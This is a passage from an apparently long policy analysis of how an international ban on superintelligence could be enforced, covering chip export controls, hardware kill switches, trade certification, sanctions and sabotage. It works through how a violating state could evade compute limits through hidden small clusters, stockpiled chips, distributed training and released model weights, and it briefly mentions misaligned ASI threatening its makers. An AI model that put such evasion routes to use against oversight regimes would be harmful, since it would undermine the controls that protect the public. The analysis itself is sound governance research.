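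Both drafts let the head of the technical staff tighten the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Members could therefore respond quickly if designers found a way around the definition of a restricted chip, as Nvidia did with the H20.

### Taking back the chips

A member that defected would already have its chips, so the withdrawal terms in the MIRI drafts cover those chips. A government could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or send them to a place abroad that the council approved. The remaining members could still act against it later if it tried to build ASI.

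These terms go further than those of past treaties, and a government that wanted to build ASI would have strong reason to ignore them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea's exit from the NPT as an example.

They suggest stronger measures that their draft does not require. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize the chips if their owner left. Or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew their licences.

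A renewable licence would work somewhat like snapback. If every government on the panel had to approve a renewal, any one of them could switch the chips off by refusing, and no government could veto the penalty. But one hostile government could also shut down the chips of a country that had done nothing wrong. Requiring only a majority to approve would reduce that danger, but more governments would have to refuse before the penalty took effect. China has complained of alleged backdoors in the H20, so it would presumably demand a say in any such system.

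The "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies on similar technology. The proposal combines export controls and production caps with a chip registry, checks on buyers and limits built into the hardware. One such limit is *offline licensing*, which allows a chip to do only a set amount of work before its owner needs a new licence. The paper compares this kind of enforcement to payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers receive their wages. Regulators would also seize illegal chips and fine data centres that broke the rules.

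Most of these hardware limits are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip controls able to resist tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then. Until such controls exist, members would have to rely on people inspecting the chips.

Under the pause-button proposal, officials could also lower the training limit when a new model matched earlier ones on a wide range of tests with less computing. This would keep the limit from becoming looser as algorithms improved, though officials could lower it only after somebody had trained the more efficient model.

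### Chips for states that accept safeguards

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a milder system in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. The agency would set standards for frontier AI and check that governments applied them. A country that lost access to new chips could regain it by complying. The agreement would not prohibit large training runs, so it would need changes to support a ban on ASI.

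Belfield would build the system in four steps, beginning with a registry that recorded each advanced chip and its owner. He thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry. Sellers would then keep a record of who was responsible for each chip, and auditors would check samples. New chips would then have built-in security features. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only after the first three steps.

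The agreement would affect much less trade than the MIRI drafts could. Belfield and his colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are the most advanced AI chips. Belfield also expects the threat to remain strong over time, because a country that stopped receiving new chips would soon fall behind. Falling behind could matter a great deal to a government that wants to compete, but it would matter less to one that already had enough chips to break a fixed limit.

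Belfield considers three objections:

- **Smuggling.** The agreement would give outsiders a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. He replies that existing export controls already do this, and that most assessments in 2024 found little diversion. Later estimates of smuggling to China have weakened the second part of his reply.
- **Hierarchy.** Like the NPT, the agreement could seem to divide the world into countries that may have a powerful technology and countries that may not. Belfield expects buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent limits on their access. He replies to critics in general that US controls already affect the whole world market and are likely to continue. A treaty with published conditions might be fairer than those controls, but smaller countries could reasonably want a say in setting the conditions.
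- **Conflict with China.** China might see the agreement as another attempt to hold it back. Belfield points out that it would give China a way to regain access to chips by accepting safeguards, which US controls did not offer. The United States has since allowed some H200 sales without asking for such safeguards.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with US allies and without China. In 2024, the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar coalition called "Chips for Peace". Its members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with other countries, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The name recalls President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

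A coalition that excluded China could start sooner, because it would not need China's consent. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if export controls and good security preserved the US lead, an international agreement might be unnecessary for a while, since the US government could control frontier AI through domestic law. But the US lead is probably less than a year, so a coalition that slowed its own laboratories would soon lose that lead unless China stopped too.

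### Closing markets as well as cutting off supplies

All these proposals depend heavily on controlling chips, so they are hard to use against the United States, which designs the best ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that members also close their markets to AI products from countries that break the rules. American AI companies earn money from customers abroad, so this could hurt the United States in a way that a chip embargo could not.

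Under this plan, an International AI Organization would certify whole countries instead of individual companies. To qualify, a country would need adequate AI laws and a regulator able to enforce them. It might, for example, require licences for training runs above 10^24 FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chain used AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell chips to that country.

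Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits governments but does not ground planes. The US aviation regulator assesses for itself whether other governments meet the standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its government does not.

Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, each member would have to write the trade bans into its own law before it could be certified, and could lose its certificate if it repealed them. When a country lost certification, the bans would take effect without each member having to vote again. Governments would therefore have to coordinate to spare a violator, rather than to punish one as they normally do, which should make it harder for a single government to leave the cost of enforcement to others. The MIRI drafts have no comparable mechanism for sanctions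 against a member that cheats.

Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch, since governments would have to commit in advance to bans that might hurt their own companies. It could also unravel. If a very large market left, the remaining members would have to either cut off trade with it or weaken the rules. Some might leave too, which would raise the cost for those that stayed. Trager and colleagues think the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

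Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban to goods designed with AI, much as they would have struggled to identify circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services, because governments could require sellers to prove where they trained their models.

The plan has a more basic limit as a way to prevent ASI, because it covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, since they expect agreement on those to take longer. A government could keep its certificate, and its access to foreign chips and markets, while its military worked on systems that the MIRI drafts would prohibit.

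## Would the tools hold against a state set on breaking an AI ban?

Export controls limit the flow of new chips, but a state that plans to break a ban on large training runs may have bought the chips it needs years earlier. How well the tools work depends on how many chips the state already has and how many it needs.

### How many chips does a violator need?

At half its top speed of 990 trillion operations a second, one H100 would reach the treaty ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in:

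10^24 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 23,400 days

The job takes proportionally less time with more chips, so 1,000 H100s would need 23 days and 16 would need four years. Scher and colleagues' estimate of two years for 16 chips assumes 8-bit numbers.

Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so a state could cross it without building ASI. Nobody knows how much computing ASI would take, so the table's last column, which shows a run a thousand times larger, is only an illustration.

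| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 1.5 million | 22 minutes | 16 days |

The cluster in the bottom row is the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Large clusters would take longer than the times shown, because chips spend more of their time waiting for one another as their number grows.

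Even a small undeclared share of a large chip stock can therefore matter. The 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that Nanos and colleagues believe are in China would equal about 1.07 million H100s. If China joined an agreement and declared 99 per cent of them, the undeclared 10,700 could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days.

Under an embargo, such a stock would shrink very slowly. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them, 590 of an original 1,000 would still work after five years, and they could reach the ceiling in 40 days. The stock would take 39 years to fall to 16 chips.

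A violator may not need one large site. Under the draft treaty, a cluster of up to 16 H100s can stay undeclared, and 63 such clusters would hold about 1,000 chips. Ordinary internet connections are too slow to link them efficiently today, and the draft forbids linking them. But Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that AI companies continue to publish better methods for training across distant sites.

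Governments would also have a reason to build up hidden stocks before a ban began. Scher warned in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that a government expecting inspectors in a year might set up a secret data centre first. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could register the largest sites within ten days and smaller ones later. That would suit the inspectors but give owners of small sites more time to hide them.

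### Better algorithms weaken every threshold

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, or 27-fold in three years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the yearly improvement at two- to sixfold.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still found that existing estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

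The table shows what each rate would do to a job that needs 10^24 FLOP today.

| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Time for 16 H100s to do the job after three years | Years until the job needs only 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 54 days | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 35 hours | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 10 minutes | 1.1 |

The draft would not even require a run below 10^22 FLOP to be reported. Members could lower the thresholds to keep up, but not for long. At the threefold rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about half a chip after three years to stay equally strict. At the tenfold rate, it would have to fall that far in about a year and a half.

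These rates might not continue under a ban, because members would restrict research and some of the measured progress may depend on training runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, it was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A cap on training would stop such gains from growing.

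But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with limited computing might instead find methods for making better use of small runs, and a violator would want those methods. The evidence for scale-dependence is also thin. Epoch AI notes that it comes from small experiments extrapolated over five orders of magnitude, and thinks better training data explains much of the progress.

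A violator could also start from a model trained above the ceiling, since developers have already released the weights of such models and an embargo cannot recall them. The draft caps further training of these models, but a violator could reach that cap in just over two days with 1,000 H100s, or in about five months with 16.

The worst case for chip controls is a state that uses AI to improve its algorithms. Tadepalli modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is roughly the position of a state under embargo. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli's simulations leave out the chips needed for experiments and for training new models, so they may overstate the danger. Still, Barnett argues that a system able to automate AI research would make restraint far harder, because a model that takes 10,000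 or more chips to train can run on a few.

### A small state without chips

A state outside the agreement might have money and electricity but no AI chips. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost it about $31 million, or roughly twice that from smugglers. Smugglers have moved far larger quantities to China, so export controls probably couldn't guarantee that a determined small state kept its training runs below 10^24 FLOP. But the controls could keep it from getting the 100,000 chips that would make a training run of 10^27 FLOP practical.

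Skilled people may be harder to get than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model. Intelligence agencies might notice if several of them moved to a small country. Automated research would remove much of this obstacle.

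Other governments could impose sanctions in time if they noticed the purchases, because buying and installing the chips would probably take longer than the 23-day run. The United States and China could both do so with little harm to themselves. The exception is a state with a powerful protector, as North Korea has in China.

### A middle power with imported data centres

Now suppose a richer country has already imported 100,000 H100-equivalents, so export controls would no longer affect those chips. It could use them to cross the treaty ceiling in six hours, before other governments had finished discussing the first warning.

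The tools would still limit what the country could do next. The illustrative run of 10^27 FLOP would take the country eight months, and it could not import more chips to speed it up. The country would also struggle to hide the project. According to Scher, one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a site of this size would use as much power as a town.

Eight months is enough time to impose sanctions, but perhaps not enough for them to change a government's mind, since even successful sanctions have usually taken years. The quickest penalty would be to cut off access to data centres. If a foreign cloud company runs them, its home government can order it to shut out the host country. The host could seize the data centres, but would then need its own engineers to run them.

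The countries that sold the chips would have to lead the response, and they might want the violator's oil, investment or military bases. The United States put such interests first when it waived sanctions on Pakistan in the 1980s. Barnett also warns that enforcement will become harder if more countries stop aligning with either Washington or Beijing.

### A member that leaves with its chips

A member could buy chips legally for years and then leave the agreement. If it wanted to build ASI, it would probably ignore the draft's withdrawal terms and keep inspectors satisfied until the day it expelled them.

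By then, export controls would have failed to keep chips from the country, though strict controls on chipmaking equipment could still stop it from adding to its stock. Sanctions would be slow unless members had prepared them in advance. The snapback procedure for UN sanctions on Iran could take 65 days, and in that time 1,000 H100s could complete almost three training runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

It is also unclear who would impose sanctions. A close partner of the United States or China might expect its protector to block a call for sanctions in the draft's council. Other members could impose their own penalties, but the violator would know its protector might keep trading with it.

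### The United States or China

Neither country would have to import anything to exceed the ceiling. The operator of Colossus 2 could do so in 22 minutes, and China's stock of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents is also far more than enough.

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could in principle cut off chips, chipmaking machines and memory to the United States or China. They are unlikely to try this against the United States, because several of them rely on its military protection. They could keep slowing China's purchases, but they couldn't take away the chips it already has. The violator's main rival would have to impose most of the punishment, and both economies would suffer.

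The fastest penalty would be for the cheating state's main rival to leave the agreement and resume its own AI development. The rival could do this without a coalition, and the threat would be believable because few governments would keep a promise that their main competitor had broken. But carrying out the threat would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop. The threat would deter only a government that preferred a mutual halt to a race, and such a government would have less reason to cheat.

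### Can members make the stock safer?

The most useful remedy is to monitor existing chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members would move large clusters to declared sites within 12 hours' travel of a major airport, so that inspectors could reach them. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does comparable work with nuclear material, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

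Monitored storage mostly helps with detection. A government could still send in soldiers and take the chips, but it would have to do so openly. Inspectors could also slow it down by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links outside, so that the chips could run existing models but not efficiently train a large one together. The government would first have to rewire its data centre, which might take days or weeks. That delay would be a large gain when the training run itself takes six hours.

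Keeping the chips in another country would be safer still. Barnett recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having large operators rent them computing power instead. That would do little about the United States or China, but it could keep a middle power from acquiring its own stock of chips.

Tighter control of chipmaking equipment works over a longer period. Barnett thinks tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold, and would keep the machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspection. If a member without its own chip factories left the agreement, it could use up its stock of chips but not replace it. But equipment controls have no effect on a training run already under way.

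Cutting off spare parts has the same weakness. Chip factories need regular deliveries of parts and visits from service engineers, so a cutoff could gradually reduce their output. Data centres need much less outside help. Their owners can take parts from broken servers, and a training run that lasts a few weeks may finish before the shortage matters.

Members could also agree on penalties in advance. Under the MIRI drafts, the council would have to find a violation first, and proving that someone had carried out a forbidden training run could take longer than the run itself. Members could act faster if the first penalties were tied to events that inspectors can see at once, such as a broken seal or a refusal to admit them. Banks and customs services could have their orders ready. Members would need a way to correct mistakes, since cameras fail and officials sometimes block a visit for innocent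 reasons. A short freeze on payments and chip deliveries would be easier to undo than a full embargo.

But agreeing on penalties in advance does not reduce what the violator hopes to gain. If a government believed that ASI would give it lasting military dominance, even the largest realistic loss of trade might not deter it.

### Would sanctions be enough if the great powers were afraid?

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China were both very worried about ASI, a coalition they led could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. Barnett makes the related argument that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the ban on others.

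Past sanctions on North Korea and Iran were weak partly because both countries could rely on disagreements between the great powers. A small state building ASI would find fewer protectors if Washington and Beijing both thought the project could kill their own citizens. It could also expect to gain less from ASI than from nuclear weapons. As Scher points out, a country can use a bomb against its enemies, but a misaligned ASI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) would threaten its makers too.

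The argument is weakest where enforcement matters most, because a state that breaks the ban probably has leaders who don't share this fear. They may think their engineers can control the system, or that a rival is secretly building one anyway. Sanctions would then have to work through ordinary economic pain, which North Korea and Russia have endured for years.

Governments that fear ASI may also fail to enforce the rules consistently. Their leaders might believe ASI is dangerous but doubt that a particular data centre was close to producing it, especially if acting meant confronting an ally. Scher and colleagues want military action to remain available as a last resort against governments that wrongly see ASI as beneficial.

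### The case for sabotage and force

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one great power tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also support controls on chips, mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

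The breakout times above support part of their case for sabotage. Sanctions that take years to work cannot stop a training run that takes weeks, but an attack on the power supply could stop it the same day. Sabotage also doesn't require changing anyone's mind. A government that would accept any economic loss for ASI might still hold back if it expected to lose the data centre before the system was ready.

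States have carried out such attacks before. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, and they bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. But attackers have to find their target first, and small sites are much harder to find than large ones. If algorithms keep improving, dangerous projects will shrink and become harder to find.

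An attack can also come too late. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, destroying the chips that trained it does not destroy copies of the weights, and nobody can reliably verify that a developer has deleted them all. An attack would therefore have to come before training finished, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

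Attacks can also leave the attackers with less information. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent for enforcing disarmament. Iraq then kept UN weapons inspectors out for almost four years, and Iran has also kept inspectors away from its bombed sites. A country whose declared data centres had been bombed would have good reason to build the next one in secret.

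The greatest danger is that the target might strike back. A small state could do little against a united coalition, but small states are also the ones that sanctions and export controls have the best chance of stopping. The United States and China are the hardest to punish economically, and each has nuclear weapons. An attack on either country's data centres could start a war between them. Leaders might therefore hesitate to attack, and a rival that expected this would not be deterred.

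Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that covert sabotage is less provocative than bombing and can slow a project without a public confrontation. That is plausible for one or two incidents, but a ban that lasted decades would need sabotage to keep working against engineers who learned from each attack. Sabotage might be better for gaining a few months, which members could use to carry out inspections or negotiate the surrender of the chips. To end a project permanently, they would still need the other government to let inspectors back in, and promising to lift sanctions could give it a reason to do so.
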